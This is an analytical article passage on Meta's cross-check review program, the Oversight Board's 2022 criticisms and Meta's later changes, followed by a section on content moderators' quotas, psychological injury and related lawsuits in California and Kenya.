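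The corrections caused trouble in combination, because different teams could add them to the same account without coordinating. One team might exempt the shop from the spam rules, another from the impersonation rules because it ran many similar pages, and a third from the nudity rules because it sold underwear. Each team would have a reason for its exemption, but the shop would end up free of most rules without any team having decided that it should be. Meta acknowledged to the Oversight Board that poor governance had "inadvertently resulted in some entities not receiving many enforcement actions".

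This helps explain why Facebook and its critics described the program so differently in 2021. Stone described a second layer of review, which fits the queues, while the internal review complained about users who faced no consequences, which fits a user account with several corrections. Facebook told the Board that staff had sometimes used the cross-check lists to block enforcement outside the review process.

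Meta was applying about a thousand corrections a day when the Board was briefed. In September 2022, it said four were active. It did not say how many accounts had benefited, so the scale of the earlier exemptions is unknown.

### Neymar's video

The best-known failure of cross-check happened in June 2019, before Meta had added content-based review. A woman had told police in São Paulo that the Brazilian footballer Neymar raped her in a Paris hotel. After the first news reports, Neymar posted a seven-minute video on Instagram denying the accusation and showing messages and images that he said the two had exchanged. The Concord Monitor (2019) reported that some of the images of the woman were blurred. According to The Independent's summary of the Journal's account, the material included her name and nude pictures, and Neymar accused her of extortion.

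Meta's rules ban intimate images shared without the subject's consent, and the Oversight Board called Neymar's post a clear violation. But he was on the cross-check list, which, according to Marcus, kept moderators from removing it. The post stayed up for more than a day. An Instagram spokeswoman said on the Monday that the company had taken it down. An internal review counted 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram, a figure Fortune (2022) also gives. People had reposted the video more than 6,000 times.

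Meta blamed a backlog. The Board found it hard to understand how a post like this, on an account with more than 100 million followers, could fail to reach the front of a queue with any system of priorities. Facebook's own history of the program suggests that there generally was no such system until 2020. From 2013 until then, reviewers took cross-checked posts in the order they arrived. In 2020, Facebook began to rank most of them by the sensitivity of the account and the severity of the suspected violation and the penalty.

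A ranking would have helped, since the post was extreme in both severity and audience, but it might still have been too slow. Even Meta's later target of 12 hours for the most urgent cases would have left the video up for half a day, and that target applied only to the first of the extra reviews. For an account of that size, hiding the post by default during review would have protected the woman better than a faster queue. Facebook said it removed high-severity violations immediately instead of giving listed users time to delete them, but it did not do so here.

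Neymar also kept his accounts, although Facebook normally disabled an account after a single violation of this kind. The case went to the company's leadership, and the internal review recorded the decision "to leave Neymar’s accounts active", as The Independent reports. Meta eventually told the Board that removing the content was the only consequence. It later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook, although the Board did not say that the deal had influenced the decision.

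Neymar denied the rape allegation, and in August 2019 a judge closed the investigation for lack of evidence, according to TRT World's *Brazil judge ends investigation of Neymar on rape allegation* (2019). The woman faced criminal charges herself, but a court acquitted her of fraud, and the charges of extortion and slander did not go forward. These outcomes don't change how the policy applied to the video, because the rule depends on whether she had consented to the images being shared.

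It is unclear how many other listed users kept accounts they would normally have lost. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had no statistically significant data comparing the penalties for cross-checked accounts with those for everyone else.

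## The Oversight Board's 2022 criticism of cross-check and what followed

In its December 2022 opinion, the Oversight Board accepted that a company making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day needs a way to catch serious mistakes before they take effect, and it did not ask Meta to end cross-check. It objected that Meta had built the program around accounts whose owners could cause the company trouble, and had not checked whether the extra reviews led to correct decisions. The Board made 32 nonbinding recommendations. Meta responded in March 2023, and at the end of 2025 it still listed eight as unfinished.

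### Whom the lists protected

Meta gave the Oversight Board sympathetic examples of people who needed list-based review, such as users who repost hate speech to condemn it, journalists whose reports from war zones mention banned organizations, and women who share photographs of breastfeeding or mastectomies. The Board had already dealt with wrongful removals of this kind, including the Brazilian breast cancer post and a news outlet's report about the Taliban. In those cases, Meta had recognized its mistake only after the Board raised it.

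The Board concluded that cross-check seemed designed mainly to "satisfy business concerns". Meta's most serious sensitivity tag, "extremely high severity", indicated a risk that a complaint would reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. A dedicated team made sure that all eligible government officials and organizations were listed, and businesses could qualify by spending or generating a certain amount of money. Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders, whom employees with regional knowledge added case by case.

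This is good evidence about Meta's criteria. Trouble for executives partly overlaps with public importance, since wrongly deleting a president's post would concern both Meta's leaders and the country's voters. But a reporter with no contacts at Meta would rank low, even if local readers depended heavily on the reporting. The evidence about who was on the lists is weaker because Meta did not let the Board see them.

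Meta replied that giving people a voice served both its business and its human rights responsibilities, and that the line between the two was not always easy to draw. It agreed to separate them where it could. A newspaper that buys advertising belongs in both categories, but Meta could treat every such account as a public-interest one. The overlap does not justify keeping purely commercial accounts, such as shoe shops, in the same queue as war reporters.

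### Unequal access to exceptions

When Meta briefed the Oversight Board, 42% of the content in list-based review came from the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users. Accounts from the two countries made up 20% of the lists, so their overrepresentation there explains only part of the imbalance. Listed accounts from the two countries also produced almost three times as many reviews, on average, as listed accounts elsewhere, perhaps because their owners posted more or because Meta's classifiers flagged more posts in English.

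The Board connected the imbalance to Meta's revenue per person, which in the two countries was about three times that in Europe and 12 times that in the Asia-Pacific region. Revenue was one of Meta's criteria for listing a business, but the regional differences don't prove that Meta favored the two countries for their revenue.

The imbalance matters because list-based review guaranteed that a post would reach someone who could apply every exception. Posts in content-based review rarely reached such a reviewer, and the Board doubted that the ranking algorithm used there could recognize sensitive topics in less common languages. Meta also said that non-native speakers reviewed posts in some languages, with help from translation software and a tool that highlights slurs.

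Meta promised to use reviewers with the right language and regional knowledge wherever possible. It also said it would explore letting content-based reviewers apply exceptions, but only if it could first show that they did so consistently. Meta said it had not given larger groups this power before because the quality of decisions suffered. Facebook's early experience with moderators who deleted pictures of kissing makes this a reasonable concern, although Meta gave no figures for how much quality would fall.

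### More accounts than reviewers

Meta told the Oversight Board that it had "never intended to operate with a consistent backlog". It blamed rising volumes and limited staff, and said the waiting posts were likely low in severity. The Board held Meta responsible because the company decided how many reviewers to assign. The Board argued that if a decision takes weeks, the listed user is in practice exempt from the rules in the meantime.

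The shortage also affected High Risk Early Review Operations, a program for catching violations in which people check posts that Meta predicts will go viral. The Market Teams that handled this program also gave cross-checked posts their first extra review, so time they spent on a celebrity's flagged post left less time for posts predicted to go viral.

Meta committed to eliminating the backlog for listed accounts. One option it considered was applying the time limit used in content-based review to list-based review when volumes surged. If nobody reached a post in time, the previous reviewer's decision would stand. This would shorten the queue without further review of those posts, so an empty queue would not prove that Meta had enough reviewers. The Board had told Meta not to shorten the queue by having the algorithm select fewer posts, but a time limit can have much the same effect.

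### What an overturn rate leaves out

The Oversight Board objected that Meta judged cross-check only by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers cleared, and not by whether the final decisions were correct. Three invented teams, each of which reviews 1,000 flagged posts, show how much the rate can hide:

| Team | Posts the policy allows | Allowed posts cleared | Violating posts cleared | Overturn rate | Correct decisions |
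|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 480 | 20 | 50% | 960 |
| B | 200 | 180 | 320 | 50% | 660 |
| C | 800 | 480 | 20 | 50% | 660 |

Meta's measure would rate the following three teams the same. Team A is excellent. Team B leaves up 320 posts that break the rules, perhaps because it is reluctant to offend famous users. Team C wrongly penalizes 320 permitted posts.

The overturn rate also depends on how accurate the first decisions are. If Meta improved its classifiers so that fewer flags were wrong, the rate would fall and cross-check would look less effective, even if its reviewers were as good as before.

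Measuring cross-check's accuracy would not take much work. Experts who didn't know which accounts were listed could estimate the error rate to within three percentage points by judging a random sample of about 1,070 final decisions. The Board had asked Meta to compare cross-check's error rate with that of ordinary enforcement in its May 2021 decision on Donald Trump's account. In 2022, it still had no evidence that Meta tracked the accuracy of cross-check decisions. The Board wanted this data partly because it could show whether concerns other than the written policy were influencing reviewers.

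The Board then recommended that if reviewers seldom reversed flags for a certain violation or language, Meta should consider acting sooner on similar posts. Its own criticism should have made it wary of using overturn rates this way. A low rate can mean that the flags are usually right, or that the reviewers are like Team C. In a language that Meta's reviewers read through translation software, they may miss a joke that the classifier also missed. Acting sooner in that language would then make the errors worse.

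Meta refused to base new decisions on past rates, partly because it thought generalizing by region would be unfair. It also said that using past rates could create an assumption that a post broke the rules before anyone had reviewed it. The second reason is less convincing, since Meta already made that assumption whenever a post in content-based review timed out.

### What Meta kept secret

The Oversight Board repeatedly asked for the list of protected accounts. Almost five months after the first request, Meta sent data that omitted names but showed each account's type, the country and language its owner had selected, and whether Meta considered it "civic" or a "partner". About a quarter of the Instagram accounts had no country or language and belonged to neither group, so the Board learned only that they existed.

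Even the labels were of little help, because "civic" covered both state officials and "civic influencers", so the Board could not tell whether dissidents in a given country had the same protection as the government they criticized. Meta said that privacy law prevented it from sharing more. The Board, which had taken legal advice, thought Meta could have disclosed more while still addressing those concerns. Meta could, for example, have given the number of journalists and officials in each region without naming anyone.

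Meta didn't tell account owners that they were on a cross-check list, or tell people who reported a listed account's post that it would get special treatment. In May and June 2022, an average of 35% of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board, which may have kept the Board from seeing some of the most prominent disputes on the platforms.

In December 2022 Meta published a page that described both kinds of review and the categories of listed accounts. The company declined to publish the detailed criteria, arguing that people could use them to manipulate the system.

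### The 32 recommendations

The Board recommended that Meta keep a list but change its purpose. It said Meta should protect journalists, public officials, candidates, human rights defenders and people whose posts it often removed by mistake. Meta could also protect business partners, but they should lose that protection if they frequently broke the rules. The Board also said that a large following alone should not qualify anyone for protection.

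Meta accepted 11 recommendations in full and 15 in part. It declined five and said it would assess the feasibility of the remaining one, which was about telling users they were listed and letting them opt out. The table groups the main proposals by how they would work.

| Mechanism | The Board's proposal | Meta's answer in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | Review public-interest accounts separately from commercial ones, or give them priority | In part |
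| Independence | Keep government-relations staff and account managers out of the chain of command | In part |
| Choosing accounts | Publish criteria, accept nominations and require two people to approve each listing | In part |
| Applications | Let users apply for protection | Declined |
| Severe content | Hide or remove it while review continues | In full |
| Capacity | Run the queues without a backlog | In full |
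| Exceptions | Send public-interest posts to reviewers who can apply exceptions | In full |
| Public marking | Mark officials, candidates, media and commercial accounts on the lists | Declined |
| Audits | Check every listed account at least once a year | In part |
| Appeals | Allow appeals within Meta, and to the Board where its rules permit | In part within Meta, in full to the Board |
| Harm from delay | Publish the views that violating posts gain while they wait | Declined |

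Separate queues would stop business problems from delaying urgent reviews of other posts. For example, a journalist's report from a war zone would no longer wait behind a retailer's product photos.

The independence proposal addressed a conflict of interest. Meta's public policy staff lobby governments, so the Board did not want them choosing which officials to protect or supervising decisions about those officials' posts. Meta answered that its operations department, which governed the lists, was separate from public policy. But its legal and partnerships teams decided who qualified for three of the six lists, and public policy staff still gave advice on difficult posts.

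Meta promised little that was new on some of the recommendations it accepted in full. It said it already removed some "extremely high severity" content while review was pending, although the Board had described listed users' posts as fully accessible throughout. Meta did not say which violations it meant, so it is unclear whether a video like Neymar's would come down sooner. It also said it would fully implement a recommendation to give outside researchers access to data, but committed only to evaluating possible solutions.

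The Board wanted listed users to recommit to the rules and to receive direct notice of policy changes. Meta declined, partly because it thought that updating some users more often than others would be preferential treatment. That reason is hard to reconcile with cross-check itself, which already gave the same users extra reviews before any penalty.

### Public marks and applications

Meta said that marking listed accounts would attract hackers and encourage people to game the system. The marks could lead to more harmful posts and more false reports, which would lengthen the queue. The Oversight Board had anticipated much of this. It suggested stronger security for listed accounts, pointed out that many people already assumed celebrities were on the list, and said that human rights defenders and others at risk should be marked only if they asked to be.

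Meta's argument is weak for government accounts. Meta tried to list every eligible official and government organization, so a hacker could already guess that a minister's account was protected. The argument is stronger for a medium-sized company or a small news site, because a mark would tell the hacker something new. Meta could have marked only government accounts, but it rejected the whole proposal.

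A listed account is useful to a hacker because its posts stay up after a classifier flags them. Meta had also agreed to hide severe violations immediately, which would reduce the risk by leaving hackers little to gain from choosing a listed account over an ordinary one. Account owners might still abuse their protection once they knew about it. The Board proposed removing repeat offenders from the lists, but Meta would not remove accounts for their number of violations alone. It argued that an account with past violations could still suffer a damaging mistake, which is equally true of unlisted accounts with past violations.

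Meta had a better case against applications, which it said would attract bad actors and make the deserving cases harder to find. If 100,000 users applied, 2,000 of them qualified, and staff judged 95% of applications correctly, staff would list 1,900 accounts that qualified and 4,900 that did not.

Instead, Meta promised to get more suggestions from its Trusted Partners, a group of over 400 organizations and individuals from 113 countries. If they nominated 4,000 accounts and half qualified, the same staff would list 1,900 that qualified and only 100 that didn't. But a journalist whom none of these partners knows has no way to ask for protection. The Board had worried about such people because they take effort to find.

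### What changed by 2026

The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlogs for listed users and cut its enforcement exemption list by more than half. This is stronger evidence than Meta's word because the Board, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), requires proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented. But the proof comes from Meta, and neither result shows how long decisions now take or how many exemptions remain.

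Decision times are the more important gap. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta said it still planned to develop a measure of how long violating content spends at each stage of review. It was also checking other figures before deciding how to publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot compare current decision times with the average of more than five days that Meta reported in 2022.

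Technical corrections are similarly hard to assess. In 2023 Meta promised to publish every year how many accounts benefited from them, and said that its legal and policy teams reviewed new ones. But Meta also had to find unintended exemptions. In late 2024, it had no fully automated way to do this and lowered its commitment from full implementation to "assessing feasibility". It had limited the creation of new cross-check tags because a wrongly applied tag could block enforcement. Accidental exemptions, which Meta had blamed on poor governance in 2022, were therefore still possible two years later.

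Meta renamed list-based review on April 25, 2024, but made a larger change toward the end of that year, when it began to expand cross-check to more users, businesses and organizations. As part of this expansion, it moved regional staff into the final layer of review, which improved the knowledge of local languages that the Board had found lacking there. But those employees then had no time to look regularly for accounts that deserved protection, another area the Board had criticized.

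By the end of 2025, regional teams had a formal process for nominating accounts before local events. Meta also disclosed that its public policy and social impact teams typically identified the government accounts to protect. Specialists from outside those teams had begun to check the whole government list. This review adds a safeguard, but the staff the Board wanted to exclude still made the initial choices.

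Meta moved backward on separating public-interest accounts from commercial ones. In 2023 it had promised to do this in part, but in late 2025 it was only assessing feasibility and was still refining the criteria for distinguishing the two groups. It said it would reconsider the idea once the program reached a steady state.

Meta made more progress on exceptions. It planned to start training reviewers with language expertise in the first half of 2026 to apply some policies previously reserved for policy experts. A Portuguese-speaking reviewer who understood the frying-pan joke might then keep it up without having to explain it to someone else. Meta was still assessing a related proposal for ordinary users, made by the Board in an earlier case, to give priority in human review to appeals that invoke an exception.

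### More reviews for more posts

Meta's most promising change relies less on lists. According to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the cross-check teams asked the Board in March 2025 how to cover more users, which led Meta, among other things, to invest further in Dynamic Multi Review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* presents this work as part of carrying out the Board's opinion on cross-check.

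Dynamic Multi Review varies the number of reviews a post needs before a final decision. Meta says the number depends on factors such as the post's views, how fast it is spreading and how much harm it could do. Anyone's post can qualify for extra reviews, so Meta doesn't have to predict which users will need protection.

Repeated review is good at catching careless mistakes, because different reviewers are unlikely to make the same one. But it can't resolve an exception conflict, such as the frying-pan joke, if all the reviewers have the same limited powers. Turner says Meta's most specialized reviewers still handle highly sensitive posts about subjects such as activism and journalism, which helps only if the system identifies those posts. Turner gives no figures for how many errors the expansion prevented.

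### Completed recommendations and missing evidence

Meta has called some recommendations complete without providing the evidence the Board asked for. For one of them, the Board wanted to know how many accounts in each country Meta had listed because of suggestions from civil society. Meta declared that recommendation complete in late 2024, after setting up a nomination process and training staff, but said it could not share the numbers because of limits on its data teams. The process may work well, but nobody outside Meta can tell how many accounts it has added.

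In late 2025 Meta also closed the recommendations on audits and overturn rates. Meta keeps a list of accounts it has often penalized by mistake, and an automated system now sends them for reassessment before their protection expires, with frequent violators first. Meta also built an internal dashboard that tracks overturn rates and other trends. Both tools are useful, but the public report doesn't show how many accounts Meta removed or whether decisions became more accurate.

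The overall totals are even less informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company has committed to implementing "or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations. By that standard, 27 of the 32 cross-check recommendations, or 84%, counted as soon as Meta replied in March 2023. The recommendation to separate the lists still counts. The Oversight Board's own figure, that Meta has implemented or made progress on 74% of its recommendations, also combines finished and unfinished work. Meta and the Board have also agreed to replace quarterly progress reports with half-yearly ones, citing limited resources.

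The Board returned to account penalties on June 4, 2026, when it issued its first decision on permanently disabling accounts. It set out principles for accounts that target public figures and called for clear information, fair appeals and more consistency, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). Such a decision can expose an inconsistent penalty, but the Board could not tell whether listed users generally get lighter penalties without the comparison that Meta said in 2022 it did not have.

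### Was the Board too lenient?

The Board depends on Meta for its funding and information, and Meta also wrote the questions it was answering. Meta asked how to improve list-based review while "retaining business flexibility", which presupposed that the program should continue. The Board had no power to make Meta hand over the list. It allowed Meta to keep protecting commercial accounts, though it could have said that Meta should stop until it showed who they were and what the protection achieved.

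In Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025), Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, argued more broadly that effective oversight would take a much larger and faster body that could force changes in how Meta runs its platforms. The cross-check case supports his points about speed and power. The Board took almost 14 months to produce its opinion, and three years later Meta could still put off separating the lists. But the Board's inquiry did get Meta to disclose its delays, its overturn rates and the imbalance between regions, and the Board didn't need the power to give orders to achieve that.

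Evelyn Douek's complaint that the Board tends to assume more procedure is better also applies here. The Board asked for second approvals, audits and notices without estimating the resources they would require. Meta objected that a second approver would take staff away from urgent cases, but the extra work may be modest. Spending five minutes on each of the roughly 660,000 entries listed in October 2021 would take 55,000 hours, or about 30 full-time employees for a year. Nobody knows whether those 30 people would prevent more errors by reviewing posts instead.

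Others think the Board was too suspicious of extra review for prominent accounts. Meta argued that cross-check also serves the people who read those accounts, especially at critical moments. For example, if a classifier mistakes a weather agency's flood warning for spam, the harm falls on the people who miss the warning.

The argument justifies a fast review, but it doesn't justify leaving every post up in the meantime. Suppose N people would see a flagged post while it waits, and there is a probability p that the policy allows it. Let v be the loss when one person misses a permitted post, and h the harm when one person sees a violating one. Hiding the post has an expected cost of p · N · v, and leaving it up has an expected cost of (1 − p) · N · h. Leaving it up is better if

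p · v > (1 − p) · h

The audience size, N, is on both sides and cancels out. A large audience makes either mistake more harmful, so it is a good reason to review the post sooner, but it doesn't determine what to do with the post until then.

Whether Meta should hide a flagged post depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong and how harmful the post would be if the flag is right. If 90% of flags are wrong, Meta should leave a post up unless seeing a violating post is more than nine times as bad as missing a permitted one. If only 30% are wrong, it should hide the post even if seeing a violating one is only half as bad as missing a permitted one. The flood warning should stay up under almost any assumptions, because spam does little harm. An intimate image posted without consent does so much harm that Meta should hide it even if the flag is probably wrong.

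## The reviewers: quotas, exposure and psychological injury

Cross-check could give a celebrity's post five reviews before any penalty. An ordinary user's post that is sent to human review is often seen by only one person, a front-line reviewer who works for an outsourcing firm and must meet speed and accuracy targets. Much of what these reviewers see is dull, such as spam, but some is footage of killings or child abuse. Former reviewers in California and Kenya have sued Facebook over psychological injuries they attribute to the work.

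### Targets for speed and agreement

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) summarizes earlier work reporting that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands of decisions in a shift. Thousands are possible only near the fast end of that range, because eight hours without a break allows 2,880 decisions at 10 seconds each but only 960 at 30 seconds.

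Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor*, published by The Verge in 2019, describes the accuracy targets at a Phoenix site that the outsourcing firm Cognizant ran for Facebook. Auditors rechecked a sample of each reviewer's decisions, and the target was 95%. A reviewer who rightly removed a post but chose the wrong reason lost points. Reviewers could lose their jobs after a few errors in a week.

"Accuracy" here meant agreement with the auditor. One worker told Newton that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious drug sale, the decision counted as correct. The score therefore misses errors that reviewers and auditors share, which are the errors a platform most needs outside help to find.

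A small audit also makes the score noisy. Suppose an auditor checks 50 of a reviewer's decisions each week and the target is 95% agreement. The reviewer meets the target with two disagreements and misses it with three. A reviewer who agrees with the auditors 96% of the time in the long run will still miss the target in about one week in three, and one who agrees 98% of the time will miss it about once every 13 weeks.

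Under these rules, reviewers have an incentive to predict what the auditor will decide. For example, a reviewer might find a slur in a post and think there is a 70% chance that the author is using it about their own group, which the policy allows, but a 60% chance that the auditor will call it hate speech. The reviewer is more likely to score well by removing the post, even though leaving it up is probably correct under the policy.

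Escalation also slows reviewers down. At 500 decisions per eight-hour shift, each decision gets about 58 seconds, so a reviewer who spends five minutes explaining a difficult post to a specialist loses the time for five others. If the escalated post does not count toward the target, or if auditors mark unnecessary escalations as errors, a quick guess is safer for the reviewer, even though escalation would benefit the person who wrote the post.

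Workers' accounts document the scoring rules, and the score by definition leaves out shared errors. It is harder to establish how much these incentives change decisions. Quotas plausibly reduce escalation, but this is an inference. A platform could test it by adding posts to the queue that clearly need a specialist and comparing how often reviewers escalate them under different quotas.

The evidence on the effects of the material also calls for caution, because it is testimony about what people felt and believed and does not show that they decided posts differently. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which moderators reported cynicism, desensitization and detachment. Newton found workers who had come to believe conspiracy theories from the posts they reviewed, and an auditor who promoted the idea that the Earth is flat. If an auditor's beliefs affect the audit, every reviewer scored on agreement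 with that auditor has a reason to copy the auditor's decisions.

### Fewer posts, but worse ones

Better classifiers should reduce the total amount of disturbing material that people have to see, but they can increase the amount each remaining reviewer sees, because the posts a classifier handles most easily are often harmless. In the invented example below, a platform improves its classifier and then cuts its staff so that each reviewer still handles 500 posts a day.

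| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless posts in the queue | 7,000 | 500 |
| Ambiguous posts | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Disturbing posts that clearly break the rules | 1,000 | 500 |
| All posts in the queue | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 20 | 5 |
| Ambiguous posts per reviewer | 100 | 300 |
| Disturbing posts per reviewer | 50 | 100 |

Total exposure falls by half, but exposure per reviewer doubles because the platform also cuts its staff to the five reviewers the quota implies. If it kept all 20, each would see only 25 disturbing posts a day. To hold each reviewer's exposure at the original 50, it would need ten.

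The quota also becomes much harder to meet. If a harmless post takes 20 seconds, a disturbing one 40 and an ambiguous one two minutes, the original 500 posts took 5 hours and 50 minutes, and the new mixture takes 11 hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer with an eight-hour shift then has to cut the time per post by almost a third. A manager who looks only at the number of posts per shift would see no change.

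Grouping jobs by suspected violation, as Facebook's queues did, can concentrate exposure further, because a reviewer trained to handle graphic violence may spend most of a shift on it. Matching banks spare reviewers from watching copies of a video, but someone still has to watch the first one.

The size of this effect on a real platform depends on which posts the classifier removes and how many reviewers the platform keeps. A classifier that detects gore very well and everything else poorly would have the opposite effect. Spence and DeMarco note that reviewers still have to check much of what automated filters flag, which limits how much filtering can protect them.

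### How common is distress among moderators?

In the best recent survey, Spence and DeMarco questioned 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a single international firm that provides moderation for the entertainment industry. They measured distress with the CORE-10, ten questions about the previous week that give a score from 0 to 40. They found moderate to severe distress in 24.4% of respondents, and 33.75% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression.

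The study had no comparison group, but it cites figures from two earlier studies. In one, 17.2% of students had moderate to severe distress. In the other, 535 adults from the general population had an average score of 4.7, compared with 10.7 for the moderators. Neither group matches the moderators, who were mostly young men in Asia, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much distress the job adds.

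The high response rate matters because it limits how far nonresponse could have skewed the result. Most surveys of moderators recruit anonymous volunteers online, and people with symptoms may be keener to take part. An earlier survey by the same research group recruited this way and found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of respondents. In the new study, 39 of the 160 respondents (24.4%) had it. The true rate was 19.5% if none of the 40 people who didn't respond had it, and 39.5% if all of them did. If only 10% had responded and the same share of them had distress, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 92%.

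But even a perfect response rate would leave out everyone who had already quit. If moderators leave because the work is harming them, a survey of current staff will underestimate the harm. The company's trust and safety staff also sent out the survey link, which may have made some employees careful about their answers even though the survey was anonymous.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it less than monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing what happened to other people. These differences suggest that exposure causes harm, but the survey measured how often people saw content that *they* found distressing. Someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more posts distressing, so some of the relationship could run the other way. A platform's records of which posts each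 reviewer opened would be better evidence on this than a questionnaire.

In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) tracked 311 moderators who were taking part in resilience training at TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed them. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average score for secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. The researchers, who all worked for TaskUs, concluded that moderators in the program were not at significant risk of increased distress during the study.

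That conclusion is too reassuring, because the study had no group without the training and so can't show what the program prevented. TaskUs also screened applicants for psychological traits, and the first survey took place an average of two months after the moderators had started the job, so any early harm is part of the baseline.

The people who dropped out are another problem. Only 131 of the 311 had a third set of scores. The published averages imply that the other 180 were already doing worse at the second survey:

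| Average at the second survey | Secondary traumatic stress | Burnout |
|---|---|---|
| 131 moderators with a third survey | 20.4 | 17.7 |
| 180 moderators without one | 22.3 | 19.4 |

Savio and colleagues could not tell whether the missing people had left the company, declined to answer or started too late to take a third survey. If many left because of the work, the stable averages partly reflect who stayed. The differences were small, though, and both groups' average scores were in or close to the questionnaire's low range.

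Neither study used a clinical diagnosis, so we can't tell from them how many moderators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in Barcelona who did have a diagnosis. A single case can show doctors what the injury looks like, but not how common it is. Together, the evidence suggests that a substantial minority of moderators are in distress and that frequent exposure is probably part of the reason.

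### Scola v. Facebook

Selena Scola reviewed content for a contractor at Facebook's California offices for about nine months, starting in 2017. She developed PTSD and sued Facebook in a California state court in September 2018. She argued that the company had failed to provide a safe workplace and had ignored safety standards it had helped write. She asked for a fund to test and treat moderators, which would have helped people whose symptoms had not yet appeared.

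Facebook settled in 2020 for US$52 million without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement covered people who had moderated for Facebook through outside vendors in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida since 2015, a group first estimated at 11,250. Each was eligible for at least $1,000, which they could spend on a medical screening. Those with a diagnosis could claim more, and those who could document other injuries from the work could receive up to $50,000.

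Divided equally, $52 million would come to about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees. That might pay for some months of therapy but not for years of lost work, so the separate payments for diagnosed conditions were important. However, those payments favored people who could get a diagnosis and deal with the paperwork.

In the settlement, Facebook also agreed to have its vendors offer weekly individual sessions with a mental health professional and monthly group sessions, and to provide help within 24 hours for a worker in crisis. Its review software would mute videos and show them in black and white by default. The vendors would screen applicants for resilience. Facebook did not have to limit the number of disturbing posts a reviewer sees in a day or lower its accuracy targets.

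Because the case settled, no court decided whether the work had caused the injuries or whether Facebook was responsible for people it did not employ. Moderators outside the four states got nothing from the fund, even if they had reviewed the same videos.

### The Nairobi petitions

In February 2019, Facebook announced its first review center in sub-Saharan Africa, in Nairobi, run by the Californian outsourcing firm Sama. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator it calls Wabe, who had taught science at a university before joining. Within weeks, he was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows. Other moderators told Hellerstein of PTSD, depression and insomnia.

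Two sets of former moderators have sued Meta and Sama in Kenya's employment court. Daniel Motaung, a South African, filed the first petition in May 2022. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* page on his case reports that he earned about $2.20 an hour reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that he said the job advertisements had not warned applicants. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* reports that his claims also included human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting.

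In March 2023, 183 moderators filed the second petition over their dismissal, following the January announcement that the center would close. They alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the firm that took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that the lawyers called the end of the contract a punishment for organizing, while Meta and Sama described it as redundancy.

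Sama called Motaung's allegations "disappointing and inaccurate". Meta said it took its responsibility to reviewers seriously, and argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The judges repeatedly rejected that argument, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to proceed.

In an interim ruling in June 2023, the employment court held that Meta was the moderators' true or principal employer. The moderators did Meta's work with its software and followed its performance and accuracy metrics, according to DW's *Kenya*. The metrics Meta used to control reviewers at a distance therefore helped make it legally responsible for them, at least provisionally. The court called the work inherently hazardous and ordered medical, psychiatric and psychological care in place of "wellness" counseling, according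 to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators. Mediation then failed, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt.

The medical evidence reached the court a year later. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 moderators who had volunteered, out of about 185 in the case. CNN reported in December 2024 that he had found severe PTSD in 81% of them. That is about 117 people, so even if none of the unassessed moderators had severe PTSD, the rate among all the petitioners would be about 63%.

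An assessment by a psychiatrist is better evidence of PTSD than a short questionnaire. The petitioners were also a large part of the staff at the center, which had over 200 positions when it closed. But they were seeking compensation, and the diagnoses had no comparison group. By the time they were diagnosed, many had lost their jobs, and some risked having to leave Kenya because they had lost their work permits. Those losses could cause depression and anxiety and make existing trauma worse, but they are less likely to explain PTSD about particular videos. The court will have to separate these causes, and it could find Meta and Sama responsible for more than one of them.

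The amount the moderators are seeking is uncertain. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* puts it at $1.6 billion, but Nothias links that figure to a fund sought in a separate Kenyan lawsuit over violence in Ethiopia.

In 2026 both cases were still waiting for a full hearing. The court postponed rulings due in February. In April, it ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination about an affidavit, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The petitioners, now 187, dispute the affidavit's claims that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its review system had no surveillance features. The dispute over surveillance could reveal how Meta measured its reviewers' work. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition and ordered witnesses for Sama to appear.

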